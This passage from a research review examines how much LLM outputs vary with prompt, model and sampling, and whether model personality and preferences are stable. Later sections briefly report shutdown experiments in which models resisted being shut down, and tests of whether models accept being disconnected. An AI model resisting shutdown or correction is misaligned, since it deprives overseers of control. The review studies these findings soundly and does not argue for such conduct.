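Averaging explains part of the difference in the sampling shares. An answer's originality score is the average over all its ideas, and a typical answer had dozens. Unusually high and low scores partly cancel out, so sampling would probably account for a larger share in an analysis of single ideas.

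The prompt had a large effect on the number of ideas, even though it accounted for only 4% of the variance. Telling the models that they were the most creative person on the planet cut the average number of ideas from 58 to 20. The prompt's share was small because the differences between models were even larger and increased the total variance. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas per answer, and Mistral Nemo averaged 11.

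Sampling's 34% share of the variation describes few of the twelve models well. On the baseline prompt, the number of ideas had a standard deviation of 132 for GPT 5.1 and 1.5 for Mistral Nemo. The paper's standard deviations imply that GPT 5.1 alone accounted for about 60% of the sampling variance.

The "model" share includes the effects of both the weights and the providers' default settings, such as the temperature and any hidden instructions. The researchers can't separate the effects of these settings from those of training. They also can't divide the effects of training among the data recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training seed, which the refusal study was able to do.

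### The choice of prompts and models

On originality, the prompt and the model look about equally important. That result depends on which ten prompts and twelve models the researchers chose.

Besides the baseline itself, four of the ten prompts were light edits of it: a rewording, a change of format, a change of order and a version full of typing errors. The other five changed the request more by giving an example, suggesting areas to draw ideas from, warning against generic ideas, asking for step-by-step thinking or assigning the creative persona. Only the suggested areas, the warning and the persona raised originality much, with average scores between 3.8 and 3.9, compared with 3.4 to 3.7 for the rest.

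We can use the paper's averages and standard deviations to recalculate the shares for only the baseline prompt and its four light edits. For these prompts, the model accounts for about 66% of the variance in originality, sampling 18%, the prompt 10% and the interaction 6%. Someone who ran only this half of the experiment would conclude that the model matters far more than the prompt.

Changing the set of models can reverse the result. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.06 for originality, well ahead of GPT 5.1 in second place with 3.81. Removing Gemini, one of the twelve models, halves the variance between models, and the prompt then accounts for about twice as much variance as the model. This illustrates Lewontin's point that an analysis of variance is local.

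In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 12,933 answers that three providers' models gave to questions about 20 brands in eight languages. A program labelled each answer as positive, negative or neutral. Language accounted for 26% of the variance in the scores, and the brand, the provider and the prompt each accounted for between 1% and 2%. Language's share fell to 5% when he removed the English answers, but stayed between 26% and 28% when he removed any other language.

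Answers in English received 591 of the 668 negative labels, but it isn't clear that they were more critical. The labelling program was trained to recognise sentiment using tweets in eight languages, and English was the only one of them in this study. The program may have scored English differently, in which case some of the variation attributed to language came from the scoring.

A source's share of the variance can rise without its effect growing. When Żatuchin removed English, the variance between brands fell by 47%, but the total variance fell by 65%, so the brand's share rose from 1.5% to 2.2%.

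### What the prompts ask for

A large share of variation from the prompt is usually a good sign if the prompts ask for different things, and a bad one if they differ only in wording.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, separated the effect of a prompt's content from the effect of its phrasing. They gave five models 15 everyday estimation tasks. Each task had three versions that differed in one important detail, such as the user's income, and each version had 50 phrasings. GPT-4o-mini generated the phrasings by translating the question through two other languages and back into English, and the researchers kept the 50 most varied results. Each model answered every prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers analysed each model separately, so they did not estimate how much of the variation comes from the choice of model.

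The table shows three results for Llama 3.3 70B and one for a much smaller model.

| Model and task | Important detail (%) | Phrasing (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, federal tax on a given income | 93 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trucks needed for a given number of boxes | 81 | 2 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, travel time to Sydney from a given city | 0.1 | 9 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, federal tax on a given income | 35 | 2 | 63 |

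Sampling accounted for the largest share of the variation on average across the tasks, partly because many questions left room for different assumptions. A model asked how long a delivery route takes has to make an assumption about traffic, and at a temperature of 1 that assumption may differ from one sample to the next.

The share of variation due to the important detail depends on how far apart its three values are. The incomes in the tax question were $30,000, $50,000 and $100,000, which lead to very different tax bills. We can calculate from the published variances that if the spread in tax estimates due to income had been a tenth as large, and nothing else had changed, income's share for the 70B model would have fallen from 93% to about 12%, even though the model understood the question equally well.

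Other researchers found a similar pattern when several models scored the same set of texts for sentiment. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that differences between the texts accounted for 74% of the variance in scores. Users of such scores would want this share to be large, since scoring is meant to detect differences between texts.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT 4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each with five personas assigned in the prompt: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations answered open-ended questions and judged one another's answers for kindness. The paper attributes 79% of the variance in the scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and takes the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

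"Empathetic" and "corporate" personas should differ in kindness, so it is unsurprising that persona accounts for a large share of the variance. With personas unrelated to kindness, the model would probably have accounted for more of it. Each score also summarises many judgements, so very little sampling variation remains, as with the averages of 20 answers in the worked example.

### Variation credited to the wrong source

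*EigenBench* attributes the variance between the five models' averages to the model and everything else to the persona, so the persona's 79% includes the interaction between the two. The same method would attribute 74% of the variance in the worked example's true refusal rates to the prompt, including 3 percentage points that come from interaction.

This weakens the case for persistent dispositions. If someone randomly shuffled the scores among the five models within each persona, the model would still account for, on average, a fifth of the variance that persona alone doesn't explain. That would be about 4% of the total variance if the 79% included no interaction between model and persona, and 20% if it were all interaction. The published 21% could therefore be far above chance or barely above it. Knowing the interaction share would settle this, because a small share would mean that the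 models kept roughly the same order across personas.

A more common mistake is to sample only one answer per prompt. Without repeats, a researcher can't separate sampling variation from the other sources, so their shares are inflated. With one answer for each of the four combinations in the worked example, sampling noise would add 0.04 on average to the apparent variance of the model, the prompt and the interaction. The researcher would attribute about 49% of the variance to the prompt, 30% to the model and 20% to the interaction. The correct shares for single answers are 25%, 9% and 1%, with the rest due to sampling.

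Some sampling noise remains even with many repeats. Kunievsky and Evans average 50 answers to each phrasing, which leaves a fiftieth of the sampling variance in the average, and their published formula doesn't subtract it. On the Sydney question, this leftover noise accounts for nearly 2 of the 9 points credited to phrasing. Faghih and colleagues, who compared rewording with resampling, ran every wording several times and so avoided the larger error of counting all the sampling noise as an effect of wording.

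Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate noise from real differences between models' values. They put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. For each question, they calculated three standard deviations:

- for sampling, over a model's answers to one prompt with ten sampling seeds;
- for the prompt, over the model's answers to 30 prompts, which combined three tones with ten ways of telling the model that it was a human being;
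- for the models, over the twelve models' average answers.

The noise-to-signal ratio is the sum of the sampling and prompt figures divided by the figure for the models. Its median was 0.87, and it was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that had enough answers.

The ratio makes the noise look larger than its share of the total variance. If the standard deviations for sampling and the prompt are each half the one for the models, the ratio is 1. But the variances are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so the noise makes up a third of the total. If all the noise comes from one source, a ratio of 1 means that noise makes up half. Even so, with this much noise, a single answer is a poor guide to how a model's values compare with those of other models.

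The division between sampling and prompts is less reliable for the commercial models in this study. They answered each of the 30 prompts once, at their default temperatures, so their prompt figure includes sampling noise. The researchers' settings made the sampling figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 zero on every question, and they acknowledge that the true figure would be higher.

The ratio can be low even when one model often changes its own answer, if the models differ widely from one another. On whether homosexuality can be justified, the median ratio was only 0.57, but when the prompt changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different number from its original answer in 25 of 29 cases.

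The table brings these results together. "Remainder" means variation that the researchers did not divide further.

| Study and measure | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 12 models, 10 prompts, 100 answers each | the task, and each provider's default settings | model 41%, prompt 36%, interaction 12%, sampling 11% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | the same | the same | model 51%, sampling 34%, interaction 11%, prompt 4% |
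| Chang, Piff and colleagues, kindness | 5 models, 5 personas | the criteria for kindness | persona and interaction 79%, model 21% |
| Kunievsky and Evans, tax estimate | 3 incomes, 50 phrasings, 50 answers each | the model (Llama 3.3 70B), temperature 1 | income 93%, sampling 6.5%, phrasing 0.3% |
| Kunievsky and Evans, travel time to Sydney | 3 cities, 50 phrasings, 50 answers each | the same | sampling 91%, phrasing 9%, city 0.1% |
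| Żatuchin, sentiment about brands | 20 brands, 8 languages, 3 providers, 15 prompts | the labelling program | language 26%, brand, provider and prompt 1% to 2% each, remainder 69% |
| *Same Text, Different Numbers*, sentiment | the texts and the models scoring them | the trait scored | text 74%, model and remainder 26% |
| Nguyen and Ahmad, survey answers | 12 models, 30 prompts, 10 seeds | the question, and English throughout | no shares; median noise-to-signal ratio 0.87 |

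Averaging these percentages would make no sense, because they describe different behaviours and different ranges of prompts and models. Żatuchin's remaining 69% isn't an estimate of sampling's share, since it also contains every interaction.

### More prompts or more repeats

Variance shares are more useful for planning a test. Whether a tester should spend a fixed budget on new prompts or on repeating old ones depends on how much each source contributes to the error.

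Suppose a tester wants one model's average refusal rate over a whole class of harmful requests, and refusal rates in that class vary as much as in the worked example. Averaged over models A and B, the variance between prompts is then 0.065, and the sampling variance is 0.16. With V prompts and R answers to each, the variance of the tester's estimate is:

0.065 ÷ V + 0.16 ÷ (V × R)

Repeats reduce only the sampling term, while new prompts reduce both. The table shows the typical error for different ways of spending 100 answers.

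| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 26 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 |

If every answer costs the same and new prompts are free, asking each prompt once is always best for estimating an average. But someone has to write new prompts and check them. If each new prompt costs as much as c answers, the error is smallest when:

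answers per prompt = √(c × sampling variance ÷ prompt variance)

If each prompt takes as many resources as ten answers, this comes to about five answers per prompt. Resources equivalent to 300 answers would then cover 20 prompts with five answers each, giving a typical error of 7 points. With the same resources but either one or 20 answers per prompt, the error would be about 9 points.

Testers still need to run a prompt repeatedly when they care about that particular prompt, want to catch rare behaviour or need to measure how much of the variation comes from sampling.

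Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the same reasoning to tests that put many questions into a template. There the tester can add questions, wordings of the template or repeats. Leaving out the terms for temperature, his formula for the variance of the average score is:

question variance ÷ N + wording variance ÷ V + interaction variance ÷ (N × V) + sampling variance ÷ (N × V × R)

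Here N is the number of questions, V the number of wordings and R the number of repeats. This is why a source with a tiny share of the variance can cause much of the error in a final score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the question accounted for 43.4% of the variance in single answers and the wording for only 0.5%. After 200 questions in one wording, the question's contribution falls to 43.4 ÷ 200, or about 0.2, but the wording's stays at 0.5 however many questions are added.

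Messing then compared three ways of using the same number of calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. The first was to ask each question three times in the same wording, so two-thirds of the calls were repeats that added almost no information. The second was to ask each question once in one wording, and the estimate's accuracy stopped improving when the questions ran out. The third was to cover as many questions as possible and then use the remaining calls for new wordings, which roughly halved the error in the estimated score.

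The usual error bars don't show this problem because testers calculate them from the variation between questions under a single set-up. On MMLU, the usual standard error was 57% smaller than the one that also included variation from the choice of wording and model.

In a test of safety judgements, Messing had three models label 141 answers as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. The models mostly agreed on how many answers were safe but disagreed about which borderline ones were, and this interaction between answer and model accounted for 43.9% of the variance. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. He calculates that using three models and three wordings, without repeats, would cut the error by 49% compared with one model and one wording, but would take nine judgements per answer instead of one. Using all five wordings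 and eight repeats would take 120 judgements per answer and reduce the error by only another 3%.

Those percentages depend on whether the analysis uses probabilities or odds. When Messing analysed the odds of a "safe" label instead of its probability, the interaction's share rose from 44% to 87%, although the order of the sources stayed the same. This matters because the judges labelled 94% of answers safe, and near 0% or 100%, a change of one percentage point can be large relative to how often the rarer label appears. The wording shares are probably too low, because a language model wrote the alternative wordings as close paraphrases, and instructions written by different researchers would vary more.

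A tester can't know in advance how much variation each source will account for in a new test, so Messing recommends a small pilot. In his simulations, 30 questions in two wordings with three repeats, or 180 calls, were enough to identify the largest source of variation. Measuring the effect of wording to within a few per cent took at least three wordings and five repeats.

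## Whether personality, values and preferences hold across situations

People often describe a model as cautious, agreeable or left-leaning. Such a description implies a prediction about how the model will behave in untested situations, so it goes beyond a score on one set of prompts. Psychologists debated for decades whether such descriptions predict people's behaviour, and much of what they learned applies to models.

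### The person–situation debate

The argument began with psychologist Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He reviewed studies of the same people in several situations and found that the correlation between their behaviour in one situation and another rarely exceeded about 0.3. Knowing that a child had cheated on a test, for example, did little to help predict whether the child would lie at home.

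Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that one act is a poor measure of a person, just as one question makes a poor exam. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the averages were far more stable than single acts. In 2001 William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of behaviour. On this view, an extravert is sometimes quiet but is talkative more often than an introvert.

Low correlations between single acts and high correlations between averages are compatible. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, cite a study of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variance in trait-related behaviour was within people, not between them. That leaves about 27% for stable differences between people, so two acts by the same person would correlate at about 0.27, close to Mischel's figure. If r is the correlation between single acts, the correlation between two averages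 of n acts each is:

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.27, this gives 0.79 for averages of ten acts and 0.95 for averages of fifty.

"Consistent" can mean several things. A model might do the same thing in every situation. It might have a stable average, so that a new set of similar situations would give about the same score. Or a group of models might have a stable ranking, so that the more agreeable of two models is more agreeable in every situation. Suppose that when a user disputes its answer, model A gives in 90% of the time on films, 50% on grammar and 10% on medicine, while model B gives in 80%, 40% and 0% of the time. Neither model acts the same way on every subject, but A gives in more than B on all three. People have stable averages and keep roughly the same ranking on those averages, but they don't do the same thing in every situation.

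### What counts as one individual

Averaging behaviour across situations works for models as it does for people, and models are easier to study because a tester can repeat a situation exactly. But a person's ordinary week provides a mix of situations to average over. A model has no equivalent, so the tester has to choose the prompts, and a different choice may give a different average.

Mischel's correlations also compare people with one another, so they depend on people being different. Suppose every company's assistant refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and agrees to explain how to bake bread. Each one is predictable, but they don't differ, so there is nothing to correlate. Models' scores in two situations may therefore correlate weakly because the models are nearly alike, even if each one behaves consistently.

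It is also less obvious whether the individual is the weights, the weights together with a developer's instructions, or a character that the prompt assigns. In one early study, researchers asked Google's PaLM model to answer a personality questionnaire as many different personas, and treated the personas as a population when calculating the questionnaire's reliability. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, object that this is like having one person pretend to be many people and using the answers to show that the test works. The study had a sample of one if the individual is the weights, but if each persona counts as an individual, it measured how well PaLM can follow a description.

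Models playing characters can be too consistent. Harry and Feng tested simulated people, each defined by a fixed written profile, and found that they behaved almost the same in every situation, far more so than real people do. Real people also differ in how they react to the same situation. A crowd, for example, may make one person louder and another quieter. None of the systems tested reproduced much of this interaction between person and situation, including one that Harry and Feng designed for the purpose. Such consistency may suit a customer service assistant, but it makes simulated people poor substitutes for survey respondents.

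### Questionnaires written for people

Most personality research on models uses the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). The model completes a questionnaire by rating how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe it.

Gupta and his co-authors gave a 300-item questionnaire to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2, with 60 statements for each trait. They asked the questions in three ways taken from other research groups, and then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. The temperature was 0.01, so random sampling can explain very little of the variation. The table shows ChatGPT's average scores out of 5.

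| How the question was asked | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Lettered options, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Numbered options, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
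| Rating from 1 to 5, reversed | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

The scores differ much more between rows than between traits. ChatGPT's openness ranges from 2.57 to 4.48 depending on how the question was asked, while in most rows the five traits are less than half a point apart. This looks more like a tendency to choose a certain point on the scale than a personality. In an extreme case, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism statements under one layout.

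Statistical comparisons between ways of asking showed a significant difference in 29 of 30 cases for ChatGPT, and in between 19 and 26 for the Llama models. But studies of people have found that reversing the order of the answer options does not change the results.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, collected 693 statements from 39 questionnaires, asked models whether they agreed, and then asked again with each statement negated. A model that agrees with "I enjoy parties" should disagree with "I don't enjoy parties". This test catches models that say "yes" to everything. Such a model will appear perfectly consistent if a tester only swaps the order of "yes" and "no", but it will contradict itself on every negated statement.

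Of the 15 models tested this way, ten did about as well as random answering or worse. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Flan-T5-XL reached 60% consistency on all the checks, which also covered the order and wording of the options. Giving a model a persona didn't help overall. Even the instruction "You are a normal person" lowered consistency under negation on average. However, telling a model that it was an extravert made its answers about extraversion more consistent.

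These models are now several generations old, and even among them the better ones did best on negation. The results are mainly a warning about method, because a model can score consistently on one version of a questionnaire by habitually saying "yes" or picking option A.

### Decisions instead of self-descriptions

Questionnaires also rely on a model's description of itself, which may have little to do with how it acts. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a test that uses decisions instead of self-descriptions. It covers the Big Five and three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

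One personality test for language models began with 71 questionnaire items. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions and helped write five scenarios for each, 8,000 in total. In one scenario, a user walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. The model chooses from four pieces of advice. Two suit someone high in extraversion, such as inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class, and two suit someone low in it, such as walking alone. The model's score is based on how much probability it gives to the options that suit someone high in the trait, averaged over two option orders.

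When models could answer freely, they refused 54% of the items on a standard Big Five questionnaire but only 3% of TRAIT's Big Five items. Their answers on TRAIT were also steadier when the options were reversed, which changed 34% of them, compared with 62% on the standard questionnaire. Paraphrasing changed slightly more answers on TRAIT (25%) than on the standard questionnaire (23%).

With 1,000 scenarios per trait, much of this instability averages out. GPT-4 and Claude scored 86 and 87 out of 100 for agreeableness, and no higher than 11 on any antisocial trait. Post-trained models averaged 78 for agreeableness and 33 for extraversion, while base models averaged 67 and 47.

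The choices in individual scenarios were much less consistent. Lee and colleagues counted how often a model chose high or low options in the five scenarios built from each description. For agreeableness, all five choices matched for only 12% of descriptions, four matched for 36%, and the choices split three to two for 52%. These figures imply that two scenarios built from the same description led to the same kind of choice about 54% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected from coin flips. The rate was 55% for extraversion and 81% for narcissism, but a model that chose the narcissistic option at random 10% of the time would make matching choices about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

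TRAIT provides good evidence that models have different, stable averages, and evidence that a model doesn't act the same way in every situation. Psychologists concluded something similar about people. These averages don't show that the more agreeable of two models stays more agreeable in every kind of scenario. The evidence for stable rankings, from *EigenBench* and from Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks, is weaker.

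The averages also describe a model that has not been told to adopt another personality. When Lee and colleagues told four models to be high or low in a trait, the models scored an average of 85 out of 100 in the requested direction, and GPT-4 scored 95. High neuroticism was among the hardest to produce, with a score of 72.

Retraining can also shift a model's average trait scores. Supervised fine-tuning raised the agreeableness of Llama 2 7B by 23 points and lowered its extraversion by 23, whereas later training on preferred answers changed no trait by more than 3. For seven of the eight traits, fine-tuning moved the score towards whichever examples, high or low, were more common in its data. The preference data was almost evenly balanced, which may be why it had so little effect.

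### Places and life events

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four models and two agent systems a standard 60-item Big Five questionnaire, first with no situation described and then in twelve contexts. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage, divorce and losing a job.

The table gives the agreement between repeated runs as an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in what is being measured rather than from variation between runs. A value of 1 means that every run gives the same scores. The values in the table are for a single run.

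| System | No situation | With a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| AutoGen (agent system) | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| CAMEL (agent system) | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Averaging improves reliability here, as it did for Epstein. By the formula given earlier, GPT-4o-mini's reliability of 0.67 for one run becomes 0.91 for an average of five, which matches the figure Yu and colleagues report. However, they automatically reran any trial whose averaged reliability was 0.8 or lower, so the table probably makes the systems look steadier than they are.

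The situations changed the scores, but the paper's figures for the size of the changes are hard to reconcile. According to its text, imagining a divorce lowered GPT-4o-mini's extraversion by 10.3 points on a scale that goes up to 60, and raised its neuroticism by 11.6. The text reports even larger shifts for Claude, including a rise of more than 14 points in neuroticism. But a table in the same paper lists the average change from divorce as 1.46 for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.07 for Claude. The sizes of the shifts are therefore doubtful, as is the paper's claim that models react to life events far more strongly than people do.

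The prompt also told the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and said that the place and event might influence its thoughts. A model that reported feeling more anxious after a divorce was therefore following instructions, and one whose answers never changed arguably was not. The experiment shows that models can adjust their self-descriptions to an imagined life, but it is weak evidence about whether a coding assistant becomes less conscientious when a user mentions a divorce.

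AutoGen and CAMEL are agent systems, programs that wrap a model in extra instructions and steps. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, but scores from a single AutoGen run were much more repeatable than scores from a single run of the bare model. AutoGen's conscientiousness reportedly fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, compared with about 2 for the bare model. Whatever the exact sizes of these drops, one set of weights produced three different profiles, so a personality score for GPT-4o-mini doesn't automatically apply to a product built on it. A system can also score nearly the same on every run in one situation and very differently when the situation changes, as AutoGen did.

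Assigning a personality changed the scores more than any situation did. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 for extraversion when told to be high in it and 20.9 when told to be low. Yu and colleagues found that situations tended to lower the scores of models told to be high in a trait and raise those of models told to be low. They interpret this as the assigned personality controlling how the model reacts. A simpler explanation is that scores near either end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle.

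### Preferences as utilities

Tests of values have had similar problems. Graham and colleagues cite Röttger and others, who found that models' answers to political questionnaires were unstable and changed again when the models could answer in their own words. They also cite a more encouraging result from Scherrer and others, who found that models were mostly consistent about moral scenarios with a clear right answer.

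*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for stable preferences. The researchers tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and used the answers to estimate how often the model preferred one outcome to the other.

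They then fitted a utility to each outcome, the same kind of preference score that Trhlik and colleagues later used. In their method, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is:

p(x over y) = Φ((average of x − average of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

Φ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below the number in the brackets. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

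If a model's choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well. The researchers fitted utilities to some of the choices and tested them on others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Choosing by coin flip would produce a circle in 25% of groups of three outcomes, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

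The utilities also fitted choices involving risk. For someone who maximises expected utility, a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing is worth the average of the utility of $100 and the utility of nothing. More capable models gave such gambles utilities closer to this average. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' hidden states, more accurately in larger models. Unlike the interventions on the Assistant Axis, this shows only that the information is present inside the model, not that it affects what the model does.

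The results show that each large model ranks outcomes in a stable order when asked in this particular way. Trhlik and colleagues later found that the order mostly stays the same when the task changes. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had increasingly similar utilities, which they think may come from shared pretraining data. If so, the preferences may be stable but of little use for telling one model from another.

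Part of the improvement with scale may also come from larger models losing a habit of choosing the option listed first. A model that always chose option A would appear exactly indifferent between every pair, because each outcome is listed first half the time. Losing this habit will make a model's preferences look firmer even if the underlying preferences haven't changed.

### From utilities to exchange rates

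The paper's most striking claim is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers got such figures by fitting a curve to the utility of different quantities of the same thing:

utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

The logarithm can turn a mild preference into a large ratio. Suppose the coefficient a is 0.2 for both countries, and one Japanese life has a utility 0.46 higher than one American life. Going from one American life to ten adds 0.2 × ln(10) = 0.46, so the exchange rate is ten to one. But if both variances are 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time. A forced choice also hides indifference. Graham and colleagues note that when Khan and others offered GPT-4o a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

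### Do the preferences predict anything else?

Two replies from 2026 test whether the fitted preferences extend beyond the original choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar made controlled edits to the options. A model that prefers A to B should still prefer A when A is given more of whatever made it attractive. According to Graham and colleagues, models at every level of capability often didn't.

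This is compatible with the good fit that Mazeika and colleagues found. Their method gives every outcome its own utility and doesn't require related outcomes to be in a sensible order. The fit would be just as good if a model consistently ranked receiving $10 above receiving $500,000. A good fit therefore shows that a model ranks the listed outcomes in a stable order, but not that it values an underlying quantity, such as money or human life, that would let us predict its choices about unlisted outcomes.

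The exchange-rate curves partly answer this objection. They closely fitted GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing, which would be unlikely if its preferences ignored quantity. But the researchers left out any person or group for which the curve fitted poorly, so the published curves can't show how often the pattern fails.

According to Graham and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman found in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* that the preferences a model states do not predict how it behaves on real tasks. This is the more serious objection for anyone worried about what AI agents will do, because a model could rank outcomes consistently in a survey and ignore that ranking when carrying out a task.

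The closest thing to contrary evidence is an experiment in which Mazeika and colleagues let models answer in their own words. One question was which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, well above chance when there are many options. The preferences therefore held when the form of the answer changed. But the models were still only saying what they would do in an imaginary situation, so the result doesn't conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's.

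The link between preferences and free answers was weaker in a small model, and changing the model's preferences didn't strengthen it. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%. Its free answers matched its highest-utility option 37% of the time before the fine-tuning, and its new highest-utility option 30% of the time afterwards.

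## Whether a model contradicts itself when asked again

Suppose a customer who recently placed separate orders for a kettle and a toaster writes "refund order please". In some runs the support assistant refunds the kettle, and in others it refunds the toaster. The message is ambiguous, and the random draws determine which reading the assistant adopts. In every run it has the same disposition to refund whichever order it takes the message to mean.

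The assistant then has to book one of two couriers with the same price and speed. Even if it is indifferent between them, a weak association with a company's name may affect its choice. It might book one courier in 60% of runs and the other in 40%.

Graham and colleagues argue that researchers who measure how much a model's answers vary often mistake ambiguity and indifference for incoherence. As an example of ambiguity, they cite the shutdown experiments, where most of the resistance disappeared once the prompt specified which instruction took priority. They attribute GPT-4o's apparent preference for lives in some countries over lives in others to indifference.

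### What a neutral option changes

Mazeika and colleagues found that preference by making GPT-4o choose between two options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked it to compare the same 11 countries using two rating scales. They tested every pair in both orders, three times each, at a temperature of 1. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint every time.

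This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. Post-training probably teaches assistants to answer that all lives are equally valuable, and a model could give that answer when asked directly but still favour one country in other tasks. The forced choices may also matter in practice, because an agent that has to allocate a scarce resource can't answer "No preference". But the experiment undermines the claim that the forced choices reveal a strong preference, since a slight one can produce the same ranking.

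### Systematic and varying errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their method comes from statistics. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high has a systematic error, called *bias*. A scale that reads 3 kg too high half the time and 3 kg too low the other half has no bias, because its average reading is correct, but it has *variance*. The average squared error is 9 for both scales. In general:

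error = bias² + variance

The researchers' main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt, with three samples for each, so the variance comes from changes in the prompt as well as from sampling.

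Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or, on SWE-bench, with the number of actions it took. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3, though the researchers call the Qwen3 trend noisy.

Two other experiments suggested more clearly that larger or more intelligent systems are less coherent. In one, the researchers trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The models used greedy decoding, so the variance came from different starting points, not random sampling. In the other, a small survey, some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by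 intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal.

### The October critique

Graham and colleagues object that the ratio can be high for a model that hardly ever changes its answer. When a model answers with a single letter, the main version of the measure comes to roughly:

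error-incoherence = share of answers that differ from the most common one ÷ share of answers that are wrong

They scored some invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question with the original researchers' code.

| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Answers that differ from the most common one | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
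| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.940 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, but the usually right one gets the maximum score and the usually wrong one gets a low score. A random guesser scores lower than the model that is right eight times in nine.

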